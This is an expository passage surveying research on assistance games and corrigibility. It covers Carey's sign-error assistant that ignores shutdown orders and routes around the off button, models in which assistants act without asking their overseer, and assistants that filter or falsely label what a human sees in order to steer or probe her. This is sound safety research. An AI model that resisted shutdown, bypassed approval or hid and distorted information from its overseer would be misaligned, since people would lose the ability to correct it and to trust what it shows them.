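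Researchers have also tried to infer a person's reward function together with a "planning module", so that nobody has to list the person's biases in advance. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah described this approach in a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP. Shah and colleagues had tried it with demonstrations from several similar tasks. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, they concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. A person who is still learning a task adds another complication, because their mistakes change as they improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses this case and notes that earlier work on imperfect humans assumed a fixed policy.

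### A sign error that makes the assistant ignore its off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when designers make a single mistake. In Carey's games, known as supervision POMDPs, the human recommends an action at each step and the assistant decides whether to take it. Carey adds an off state, which the assistant can enter only from certain "button states", and a chance that the assistant's reward function is wrong.

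The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In the first game, the assistant chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The assistant expects the human's recommendations to be right more than 99 percent of the time. Its reward function is correct with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the function has a plus sign instead of the minus, so the assistant believes the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

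A faulty assistant always takes the risky option, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. If the human recommends the safe option, the assistant can only interpret this as a slip. Slips are equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's belief about θ unchanged, however often the human repeats the recommendation.

| θ | Reward function | Probability | Result if the human gives the best advice |
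|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Correct | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0 | Faulty | 0.05 | 2 |
| 1 | Correct | 0.45 | 1 |
| 1 | Faulty | 0.05 | −50 |

The average is −1.05, compared with 1.5 for an assistant that never has the fault. The human would do better without the assistant, although it works properly nine times out of ten.

Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path. Switching off is worth 0, but the faulty assistant expects 2 or 54 from continuing, so it ignores an order to shut down and the human still loses 50. If the designers instead hard-code the assistant to shut down whenever it is told to, the human can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the assistant takes the risky path anyway. This earns 1 with a correct assistant and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

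Hard-coding fails if the assistant can reach the same goal by a path that avoids the button. The faulty assistant thinks that the human might press the button by mistake, so it prefers the detour, and the loss of 50 returns. Carey considers two ways to remove this incentive:

- Designers could pay the assistant 100 for shutting down. The faulty assistant then shuts down, but so does the correct one, and the human gets nothing from either.
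- Designers could pay the assistant whatever it would have expected to earn by carrying on, so that it has no preference either way. If the detour costs the assistant 0.01, it goes to the button and accepts shutdown. If the detour earns it 0.01, perhaps because it can put the button's parts to some other use, it avoids the button.

The earlier theorems on deference assume that the assistant's belief about θ is correct given the evidence, so they do not cover these games. Carey also examines a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which the assistant obeys for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts the human's orders. If the predictions are poor, it obeys permanently. This safeguard fails if a bug makes the assistant treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. Its predictions then look perfect throughout the trial, but afterwards the assistant performs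 the bad action every time, and if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

Carey proposes making shutdown depend on as little code as possible. A small module, simple enough to verify rigorously, would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it. All this would have to hold even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions contained serious errors. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not present one. Verifying the module is probably easier than getting the incentives right, since the incentive to avoid the button came from the rest of the assistant, which nobody had verified.

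A defender of assistance games can reply that any method fails if people implement it wrongly, and that Carey's faulty assistant is unusually resistant to correction because it gives no probability to the correct reward function. A little doubt can be enough to make the assistant follow good advice, provided that the doubt covers the mistake the designers actually made and the assistant trusts the advice. Suppose the assistant in the first game thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the sign should be a minus, and that the human recommends the wrong option 0.5 percent of the time. When the human recommends the safe option, the assistant's probability that the risky one would lose 50 rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. The risky option then looks worth about −11, so the assistant follows the advice. If it thought the human was wrong 1 percent of the time, the risky option would still look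 worth about 2, and a single recommendation would not change its choice.

### An assistant that does not expect people to signal

An assistant's model of the human can also be wrong when the code has no bugs. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the assistant assumed the human acts as if alone, so its belief in shape A could rise from b to at most 2b/(1 + b).

This ceiling comes from a more general formula. Suppose an action is among k equally good choices for someone with the true goal and among m for someone with the rival goal, where m is at least k. For a human who never errs, the assistant's belief in the true goal becomes

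mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

For a block at the side, k is 1 and m is 2. If k and m are equal, the assistant learns nothing from the action.

The human places one of the two remaining blocks, and then the assistant places the other. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the payoff and each wrong block subtracts 1. Suppose b is 0.2 and the human wants A. If the human puts a block at the side, the assistant's belief in A rises to one third. It then expects a payoff of 2/3 from adding another at the side and 4/3 from adding one on top, so it completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the assistant becomes certain of B and adds the side block. Either way the human gets B and a payoff of 0, although cooperation could have produced a payoff of 2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this assistant incorrigible in the short term,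 because nothing the human does can change the result.

Their remedy is an assistant that treats the human's actions as deliberate signals. It works out what the actions mean in steps:

1. It imagines a human who acts as if alone.
2. It imagines a naive assistant that learns from that human and sometimes makes mistakes in its own choices.
3. It imagines a second human who anticipates the naive assistant and chooses the move that leads to the best result.
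4. It interprets the real human's move as if this second human had made it.

If b = 0.2 and β = 1 for the naive assistant, a human who wants A expects 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. A human who wants B expects 1.32 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The side therefore now signals A and the top signals B. A perfectly rational human can get either shape built, whatever the assistant's prior.

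This depends on the imagined naive assistant making mistakes. If it always made its best choice, both moves would be worth the same to the human, and neither would be a signal. Even with the mistakes, the moves differ only slightly in value, so the assistant has to believe that the human chooses quite precisely. By the formulas in the paper, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief in A to only 31 percent if it sets the human's β at 1, but to 71 percent at 5 and 95 percent at 10. The assistant builds A only if it sets β above about 2.7.

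Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal policy pair in what they call action-separable games. In these games, each goal has signalling moves that no other goal shares, and signalling loses no reward. The human and the assistant then do as well as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. Harriet's paperclip game is not action-separable, because she has only three moves to signal infinitely many values of θ. Games in which one move is best for several goals are not action-separable either.

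They tested the method by calculating the assistant's belief in the block game for many priors and levels of rationality. As the human became more rational, the conventional assistant's belief levelled off at the ceiling, while their assistant's belief approached certainty. No people took part, so the test confirms the algebra but does not show whether people would send such signals.

Evidence from people is less encouraging. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a "literal" assistant, which assumes that the human acts as if alone, with a "pedagogic" one, which assumes that the human is teaching it. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a pedagogic assistant with a human who is not teaching does no better than a literal assistant with a human who is teaching. The average payoffs below, from the block game with b at 0.2 and players who never err, illustrate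 this.

| | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pedagogic assistant | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pedagogic assistant does badly in the left-hand column because someone who wants B and isn't signalling will start at the side half the time, and the assistant takes this as a request for A.

Milli and Dragan then used data from 60 online participants, who moved around a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or cost two points. Some participants were told they would earn points only for their own moves, while others were told they would also earn the points of a learner who would watch them. In both groups, the literal assistant worked out which colours were safe at least as accurately as the pedagogic assistant. The pedagogic assistant did slightly worse even with participants who were trying to teach, though the difference was not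 statistically significant. The teaching model fitted only 70 percent of these participants better than the literal model did.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pedagogic assistant gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in the block game, where someone who wants B and gets A from the pedagogic assistant can learn to start on top next time, whereas someone who wants A has no way to get it from the literal assistant. But the literal assistant does better on average until people learn the code, and they may not get a second try if the results are irreversible.

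### Whether a small error is fatal

Nobody expects a perfect human model, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to nearly correct preferences. Skalse and Abate proved that it sometimes doesn't. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the learner makes even a tiny error about how strongly a person discounts the future, nothing guarantees that the reward function it infers is closer than 0.5 to the person's true one, and at that distance the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for a tiny error about how actions change the world, but an error in β does no harm.

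The discount factor matters because some rewards cancel out over time. Take a reward function R and add an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. For someone with discount factor γ, the extra rewards sum to a constant, so they don't affect behaviour. Suppose the assistant thinks Harriet's discount factor is 0.99. R then explains her behaviour equally well with or without the extra rewards, and the assistant may settle on either version. If her discount factor is really 0.98, the extra rewards no longer cancel. With Φ equal to 1,000 at the office and 0 elsewhere, they leave a bonus of 10 each time she arrives at the office. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so a small error in the discount factor can produce a bonus that outweighs everything she cares about.

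Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too found that a small difference between real and assumed behaviour can cause a very large error in θ, but their example assumes that the human's biases affect exactly the actions in the data. They also proved that if both the real and assumed policies are "strongly log-concave", the expected squared error in θ is at most 2/c times the average difference between them, where c is a positive constant. A better human model therefore lowers this upper bound. Strong log-concavity roughly means that an action cannot lose appeal as a reward parameter rises and then regain it as the parameter rises further. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with simulated and real human data, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

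Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when log-concavity holds, and that their measure can rate two reward functions as close even if the functions rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. The results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate study what could go wrong across all reward functions, and Hong and colleagues study what happens under favourable conditions. Restricting the possible reward functions might exclude the extreme cases, but designers would have to be sure that they had not excluded the true reward function.

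Assistance games may have narrow safety margins because a slightly wrong model of the human could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful assistant could do great harm with it. Some defenders accept this but doubt that a small error would make an assistant willing to kill people. There is an enormous amount of evidence that people do not want to be murdered, and only a badly wrong model would fail to reflect this.

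Critics answer that the danger lies in futures unlike anything people have experienced. An assistant that learns only from goal-directed behaviour has to judge such futures by whether people's actions make them more or less likely. But someone who would love to live in a utopia does not write the program that would create one, though a Boltzmann-rational person with that option probably would. The assistant's conclusions about utopia therefore depend heavily on how it explains why the person didn't write the program.

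Defenders reply that people can tell the assistant that some futures would be terrible. This helps, and any realistic assistant would learn from speech as well as action. But the assistant also needs a model of when people's words are reliable, and people can only judge a future that someone has described to them accurately. The evidence about murder is a good reason to expect a moderately wrong model to get familiar questions right, but a weaker reason to trust it with a choice between futures that nobody has seen.

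An assistant can also disobey without being dangerous. Suppose that in an off-switch game of 100 rounds, plan *a* loses 1 each round and plan *b* gains 1. The assistant proposes *a*, and the human tells it to switch off. It correctly infers that *a* is bad, but switching off would forfeit up to 99 from *b*, so it stays on, does nothing and asks about *b* in the next round. Unlike Carey's faulty assistant, it doesn't carry out the plan that the human tried to stop. The disobedience goes away if the human can also answer "wait", because an order to switch off then means that no plan is worth trying.

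### Why more capability does not repair the error

A highly capable assistant would notice that its model of the human was wrong if the error led to bad predictions and it had a better model to switch to. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer predicts Harriet's behaviour perfectly and still cannot tell her preferences from their opposite. They conclude that present methods of inferring rewards, however powerful they become, cannot identify a reasonable reward function unless someone builds in normative assumptions.

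A model that predicts human behaviour better can be worse at inferring human goals. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observations. One model assigns the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but when Bayes' rule is used to infer the goals from the behaviour, it assigns a lower probability to the true goals (1/8 against 4/27). An assistant that improved its human model only by predicting people better could therefore become worse at inferring what they want.

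More evidence also makes an assistant with a wrong model more confident. Suppose Harriet always books the first hotel on the list because she is in a hurry, and the assistant thinks she is Boltzmann-rational with β equal to 1. It considers only two possibilities, that the first hotel is worth 1 more to her than the second or 1 less. Each booking multiplies the odds that she prefers the first hotel by about 2.7. After ten bookings the odds have risen by a factor of about 22,000, although she has never compared the two. If she then says that she prefers the second hotel, the assistant may treat this as a mistake.

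Russell proposes that the assistant never rule out any hypothesis completely. It would start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complex ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. This could correct an error like Carey's sign mistake, if the computation were feasible. It would not help when different explanations fit the evidence equally well, because the assistant would never have a reason to look further.

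A very capable assistant might well work out that its designers had meant something else. This would change its behaviour only if, under its model of the human, the designers' intentions were evidence about what to do. While people could still switch the assistant off, they could use its abilities to try to build a better model, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the new model was better.

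## An assistant that knows what its overseer does not

In the hotel example, Harriet knows everything relevant to the booking. But an assistant that has read a whole codebase or inspected a warehouse shelf knows things that its overseer does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied whether an assistant defers when both sides have private information. In their model, the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human never errs, the two players share one payoff, and each understands the game correctly.

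### The File Deletion Game

The game lasts one round:

1. Chance draws a state of the world, S, from a prior that both players know. The state covers everything relevant, including what the human prefers.
2. The human and the assistant each receive an observation that depends on S. Neither sees the other's.
3. Play continues as in the original off-switch game: the assistant acts, waits or switches itself off, and the human decides if it waits.

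Both players receive u_a(S) if the plan goes ahead and u_o(S) if it does not. In the examples below, u_o is always 0. Waiting does not reduce either player's payoff. Garber and colleagues look for optimal policy pairs. Finding one is computationally hard in general (NP-hard), but small games can be solved by hand.

In the paper's main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for deleting them works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely.

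| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

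Suppose the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. If the user keeps to the same rule, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Her rule is right for modern code, but it would have her block legacy code on the system where it works and allow it on the system where it fails, so the assistant does better by not asking her about legacy code.

No other pair of policies does as well. A perfect pair would run the code only in the two cases with positive payoffs and earn 2. But a user on version 1.0 would then have to approve legacy code and refuse modern code, which she cannot tell apart. The next best outcome is to run the code in every case except the crash, and only the pair just described achieves this.

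The assistant shares the user's payoff, and she gives the right answer every time it asks, so neither bad goals nor human error can explain the result. The result could not arise in the original off-switch game, where the human knows everything the assistant knows, or in the signalling version by Benavoli and colleagues, where only the human has private information.

### When one player knows everything the other knows

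Deference is easier to analyse when one player's information adds nothing to the other's. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it tells you nothing more about the state once you know what the human observed. They proved that in this case, at least one optimal policy pair has the assistant always wait. If the human's observation is redundant instead, at least one optimal pair has the assistant never wait.

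To see why, suppose the assistant's observation is redundant and the assistant also receives a perfect copy of the human's. The copy cannot lower the best achievable payoff. The human can make every decision herself without loss, because she knows everything the assistant knows. Her decisions don't depend on the assistant having the copy, so she can make the same ones without it. Always waiting is therefore also optimal for the assistant when it has no copy.

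The original off-switch theorem is a special case of this result. The new version also covers an overseer who lacks much of the relevant information, as long as the assistant knows nothing useful that she doesn't. Less reassuringly, the result also shows that an assistant that sees everything its overseer sees, including her preferences, never needs to defer to her, however rational she is. This matches Yudkowsky's argument about the fully updated assistant.

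### Why obvious remedies can reduce deference

Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where the assistant defers less when the human learns more, and others where it defers less when the assistant itself learns less.

In a variant of the file game, the operating system is equally likely to be any of three versions, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| Payoff if the code runs | Type A | Type B |
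|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses on 1.x and approves on 2.0. The assistant always waits for her decision, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the full number, she also approves on version 1.1, where type B code is valuable. But this makes her a worse judge of type A code, because she now approves it when it is worth −2 and still refuses it when it is worth +1. Waiting for her decision on type A code would add −2 + 3 = 1 to the total, while running it at once adds 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3.

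Restricting the assistant can have the same effect. Suppose it can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but may introduce new ones. The programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the assistant can count the bugs.

| Payoff if the assistant tries | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell all three levels apart waits when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When it waits, novices accept its help and experts refuse it, so it avoids every loss and its payoff is 11/6. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few. Otherwise it goes ahead, which loses 1 when an expert has some bugs but still gains 2 when an expert has many. Its payoff falls to 10/6, and it waits less often.

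These two examples work equally well if the human draws no conclusion from being asked, so they don't depend on subtle coordination. Giving such a human more information can even be harmful. In another of the paper's examples, it lowers the payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, which would give the assistant a reason to keep her less informed.

Communication seems a more direct remedy, since the assistant could tell the human what it knows. Garber and colleagues let each player send one message from a fixed list before anyone acts. Sending a message does not itself change the payoff. In the game below, the assistant observes X, Y or Z and the human observes one of four equally likely rows. Each entry is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of its column.

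| Human observes | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Row 4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

(The paper has +1 where this table has +1.5. With +1, acting without asking on Z only ties with a policy of always waiting, so the example needs the slightly larger number.)

If the assistant can send no information, it always waits, the human approves only in row 4, and the payoff is 30/4, or 7.5. With two possible messages, the assistant's best strategy is to use one for X and the other for Y, wait in both cases, and act without asking on Z. This gives a payoff of 39.5/4, or about 9.9. Using one message for both Y and Z and always waiting gives only 9.75. Since X and Y can be arbitrarily rare, allowing one more possible message can turn an assistant that always asks into one that almost never does.

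Restricting what the human can say may also make the assistant wait less often and lower the payoff. In one game, taking away the human's one-bit message reduces how often the assistant waits from 40 percent of the time to 20 percent, and the payoff falls from 1.3 to 1.

In all these examples, information and messages change the cases in which the two players can arrange for the plan to go ahead. The best new arrangement may require the assistant to wait more often or less often. The user can also learn from the assistant's decision to wait. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern.

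Full communication in either direction removes the difficulty. If the assistant can report everything it has observed, some optimal pair has it always wait, whereas if the human can report everything, some optimal pair has it never wait. Either arrangement earns the perfect score of 2 in the file game, so designers have no reason to prefer one based on payoff. Designers who value oversight for its own sake would have to build a channel from the assistant to the human with enough capacity to carry everything the assistant observes. This is simple when the message is "legacy" or "modern", but much harder when the observation is a million lines of code.

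Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases occur in practice. Their examples prove that giving the human more information does not always make the assistant more deferential, but they are no reason to keep people ignorant. In the variant of the file game, informing the human raised the payoff even though it made the assistant ask less often.

### Correct help or a failure of control

The assistant in the File Deletion Game is helping correctly, judged by the payoff. A user who understood the game would choose the assistant's policy in advance, even though one time in four it runs code she would have stopped had she known. Requiring the assistant to wait every time would lower her average payoff by 3/4.

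Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff the players maximise in the model may not express everything a person cares about. An assistant that bypasses the off switch to maximise that payoff also bypasses the person's chance to object on other grounds.

The overseer is worse off if she cannot check why the assistant didn't ask. She sees that it ran the code without asking and, on version 2.0, that the code failed. An assistant with a faulty compatibility check, or with a different goal, could leave the same record. This doesn't matter in the model, because she knows the assistant's policy and knows that it shares her payoff. A real overseer has to consider that the assistant may have a different one.

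The following rough calculation extends the file game and is not a published result. Suppose that a sound assistant earns 7/4 if it may act without asking, and that a faulty one loses 100. If the designers require approval every time, the user decides by her version number alone. Suppose that she then gets 1 whether the assistant is sound or faulty. Letting the assistant act without asking is better only if the probability of a fault is below 0.75/101.75, or about 0.7 percent. An overseer who cannot establish that the probability is this low has good reason to require approval, even if her assistant is in fact sound and the requirement lowers her payoff.

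*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds this insistence into the assistant. The assistant's utility has five parts in lexicographic order: deferring, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It therefore waits regardless of what either player knows, so informing the human cannot make it wait less. In the file game, this assistant would earn only 1 if it said nothing, but Nayebi lets it send messages. Truthfully reporting the code type would raise the payoff to 2, so the task part of its utility, though lowest in priority, gives it a reason to report.

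Nayebi also proves that an assistant can satisfy the corrigibility conditions and still leave people worse off on average, or benefit them without being corrigible. To guarantee that the human does not lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that shutting down is harmless to begin with and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she refuses whenever stopping looks better given all that she has seen and been told. An assistant that always waits leaves the decision to her, but she may not know enough to make it well.

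### When the overseer learns nothing from being asked

A follow-up from July 2026 describes a case in which the assistant's silence does harm. In Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, an assistant operates a robotic arm in a warehouse and proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way. The operator on the floor cannot see this and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30 percent. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so on average she expects

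0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

Asking reduces the payoff by 100. If she draws no conclusion from being asked, she will approve, since she would refuse only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34 percent. The assistant can foresee this, so it brings down the stack without asking to avoid that loss.

If the operator knows that the assistant asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops the retrieval as soon as it asks. Asking is worthwhile if the probability that she minds toppled stacks exceeds 100/840, or about 12 percent, and the assistant in Tong's example puts it at 50 percent. Asking only about hazards gains 96 on average compared with never asking. If the assistant instead asked about every retrieval and said nothing more, she couldn't tell from a request whether it had found a hazard, and she would approve the hazardous retrieval.

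The accident happens partly because Tong's assistant can only go ahead or ask. The assistant in Garber and colleagues' game can also switch itself off. With that option, Tong's assistant would drop the plan unless an operator who didn't mind toppled stacks would gain more than 840 from it.

Tong also studies repeated rounds, which the earlier game leaves out. The operator may learn from accidents, since 90 percent of hazardous retrievals end in a way that safe ones never do. The assistant can teach her sooner by asking, even though she will ignore its first request. She then works out what the request meant and stops the retrieval in every later round. Because the benefit comes a round later, the assistant has to be slightly surer that she cares before asking. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold rises from 12 to 13 percent. Tong does not find the best combination of these methods.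 The model also assumes that a round leaves no lasting physical effects, but a collapsed rack does, and after some accidents there would be no later round in which to use the lesson.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) illustrates the burden of giving feedback with a household assistant that asks whether to switch off before it picks up each mug. The assistant is corrigible but practically useless. Asking about whole plans would save time, but long plans are harder to judge, so the human makes more mistakes.

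Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, are more optimistic about repeated, burdensome oversight. At each step the assistant chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. They show that any extra autonomy that benefits the assistant cannot harm the human if two conditions hold. The first is that whenever a player changes its own policy, the change in its value matches the change in a single function shared by both players. The second is an assumption about the burden of asking. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the assistant learned to ask near the lava and the simulated human learned to oversee there, though this human could only pick a random move that avoided immediate danger. But as Tong points out, their game gives both players full information. The simulated human didn't know the task but could recognise lava, while the warehouse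 operator has no such warning.

### An advantage in reasoning

Garber and colleagues treat the assistant's advantage as extra information, and they suggest that faster computation is one way it might observe more. This leaves out much of what makes a capable machine hard to oversee. Suppose a novice and a strong chess program look at the same position. Neither has a private observation, so the result on redundancy implies that the novice can make every decision without loss. That would be absurd advice in a real game. The model implies it because it assumes that each player draws every correct conclusion from what it sees, but the program's whole advantage is that it draws correct conclusions the novice misses.

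One could try to repair the model by treating the program's verdict, "this move loses", as a private observation. The program could then communicate all its private information in a few words, and a perfectly rational novice who knew that it shared her payoff would believe them. But a real overseer cannot check the verdict without the reasoning that she lacks. If she distrusts it, she falls back on her own weaker judgement, and if she always accepts it, the assistant determines the answer even if it waits for her approval every time.

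## An assistant that interferes with what the human sees

In the games of Garber and colleagues, chance determines what the human observes. Real assistants often control this by filtering search results, shortening documents or choosing which warnings to pass on. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's payoff might give her less information than it freely could.

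### What counts as interference

In this version of the assistance game, the human and the assistant may each see only part of the state of the world. After every step, each receives an observation that depends on the new state and on both players' actions. The assistant can therefore change what the human sees as well as what happens.

Roughly, an action interferes if it shows the human only part of what she would otherwise have seen. Someone who reads an exact temperature can work out whether it is freezing, but someone who knows only that it is freezing cannot work out the temperature. To generalise this, let P(o | s) be the probability that the human observes o in state s after one action by the assistant, and let P̂(o | s) be the same probability after another action. The second signal is at most as informative as the first if some function F, which may involve chance, satisfies the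 following condition for every state s:

if X has distribution P(· | s), then F(X) has distribution P̂(· | s).

Anyone who has the first signal can generate the second by applying F. The same F has to work in every state because the person applying it does not know which state she is in. If no such function generates the first signal from the second, the first is strictly more informative.

An action is observation-interfering if the assistant had another action that would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the human a strictly more informative signal. An assistant that does not report something because it is busy with useful work is therefore not interfering. The definition ignores what the human already knows, so it can count hiding a fact she learned earlier as interference. Emmons and colleagues consider this a minor flaw that does not affect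 their results.

They call this interference rather than deception because it need not give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can take it into account. Interference then leaves her less certain about the state, but the probabilities she assigns still match how often things turn out to be true. The same holds if she doesn't know the policy but has accurate probabilities for each one the assistant might be following.

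### Hiding options to pass on information

An assistant with no private information has no need to interfere. Suppose it is installing CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, she expects −0.5 from running it, so she doesn't, and the payoff is 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, unlike systems that learn to hide errors because people rate them more highly when they do.

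Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair includes no interfering actions. If an optimal assistant hid something, it could show that information instead, and the human could apply F to what she sees and behave exactly as before. She knows when to do this because she knows everything the assistant knows.

This argument fails when the assistant has private information. In their next example, a user asks her computer for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. There are ten versions, some of which are unavailable, and only some of the available ones are compatible with her other software. The assistant can check compatibility, but she cannot. The assistant can only remove versions from the list. She then picks one, and both receive a payoff of 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

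The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version, so that any version left on the list will work. Each removal counts as interference, because she could have crossed the version off a full list herself. But if the assistant removed nothing, she would have to guess. The paper's formal model treats every combination with at least one working version as equally likely, so she would guess right only about 53 percent of the time. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions.

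The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can tell her which versions are compatible. If it can send her everything it observes, and messaging takes no time or effort, at least one optimal pair of policies has no interfering actions. Garber and colleagues needed the same kind of channel to guarantee that their assistant would wait. Emmons and colleagues doubt that a chat window is enough in practice, since reading messages does take time and effort, and the human and the assistant may not understand each other.

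### Why the human has to know the policy

The list example seems to contradict the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off, because the user does better with the filtered list than she would with the full one. The theorem holds for a person deciding alone because she can ignore whatever does not help her. Information can do harm when people's interests conflict. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) gives conditions under which learning more beforehand always helps the person who receives a message, and shows that it can leave that person worse off when those conditions do not hold. But a conflict of interest cannot explain the list example, because the user and her assistant have none.

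This is because the filtered list contains information that the full list lacks. Suppose two versions are available, exactly one works, and the assistant removes version 2. If the user knows that the assistant always removes the one that doesn't work, she can conclude that version 1 works. If she knows that it removes one at random, version 1 still has a 50 percent chance of working, and she no longer sees that version 2 is available. Her screen is identical in both cases, but what she can learn from it depends on how the assistant chooses which version to remove.

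Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed another rule that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human strictly more information, assuming she knows the rule. Removing incompatible versions does not interfere in this sense. It hides which incompatible versions are available, but showing the full list would hide which available versions are compatible, so neither rule gives her strictly more information than the other.

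They proved that every game of this kind has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant does not interfere. In the proof, they selected, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. Any more informative policy with the same effects would also be optimal, because the human could ignore the extra information and act as before, so they would have selected that policy instead. This extends the theorem about free information to two players who share a payoff.

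The policy definition also covers actions that involve no screen or message. Suppose an assistant knows that a door is locked. Trying the handle in front of the human would show her this without changing the door, so not trying it can count as interference.

In the CUDA example, the user can benefit from the assistant's policy without knowing it, because any version she chooses from the list will work. But if she assumes the list is complete, she will wrongly believe that every missing version is unavailable. The reason for not calling this deception applies only to a user who knows how the assistant filters.

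### Offering a false choice to learn preferences

The assistant may also interfere to find out what the human wants. In the paper's second example, a user picks one of two machines in a computing cluster for a job. Later the assistant has to pick a machine for her on its own. She cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or general-purpose processors (CPUs), and slightly whether Intel or AMD made its processor. The assistant doesn't know either preference.

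Suppose the human is choosing between two CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. If the assistant shows them accurately, she picks her favourite brand and reveals nothing about GPUs. If it falsely labels one as a GPU machine, her choice reveals her preference between CPUs and GPUs, which will matter later.

The paper assigns a value of 1 to her favourite processor now and 10 to the right type of machine later. If her two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, an accurate display gives 1 now and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. The false label gives an average of only 0.5 now, because she gets her favourite processor half the time, but 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

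The two players could earn the same 10.5 without the false label. She could pick the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of brand. But she and the assistant would have to agree on this code in advance, and she would have to use a choice about brands to answer a different question. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They say a person "acts naively" if, whenever her choice has no effect on what happens next in the world, she takes the option with the best immediate reward. In every optimal policy pair for this game, either the human doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes.

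The false label interferes in both senses, because it conveys nothing useful to the user even if she knows the assistant's rule. Letting only the assistant send messages does not remove its incentive to interfere, because the user is the one who has information to share. If both can send messages freely, the assistant no longer needs to interfere, because she can tell it her preference.

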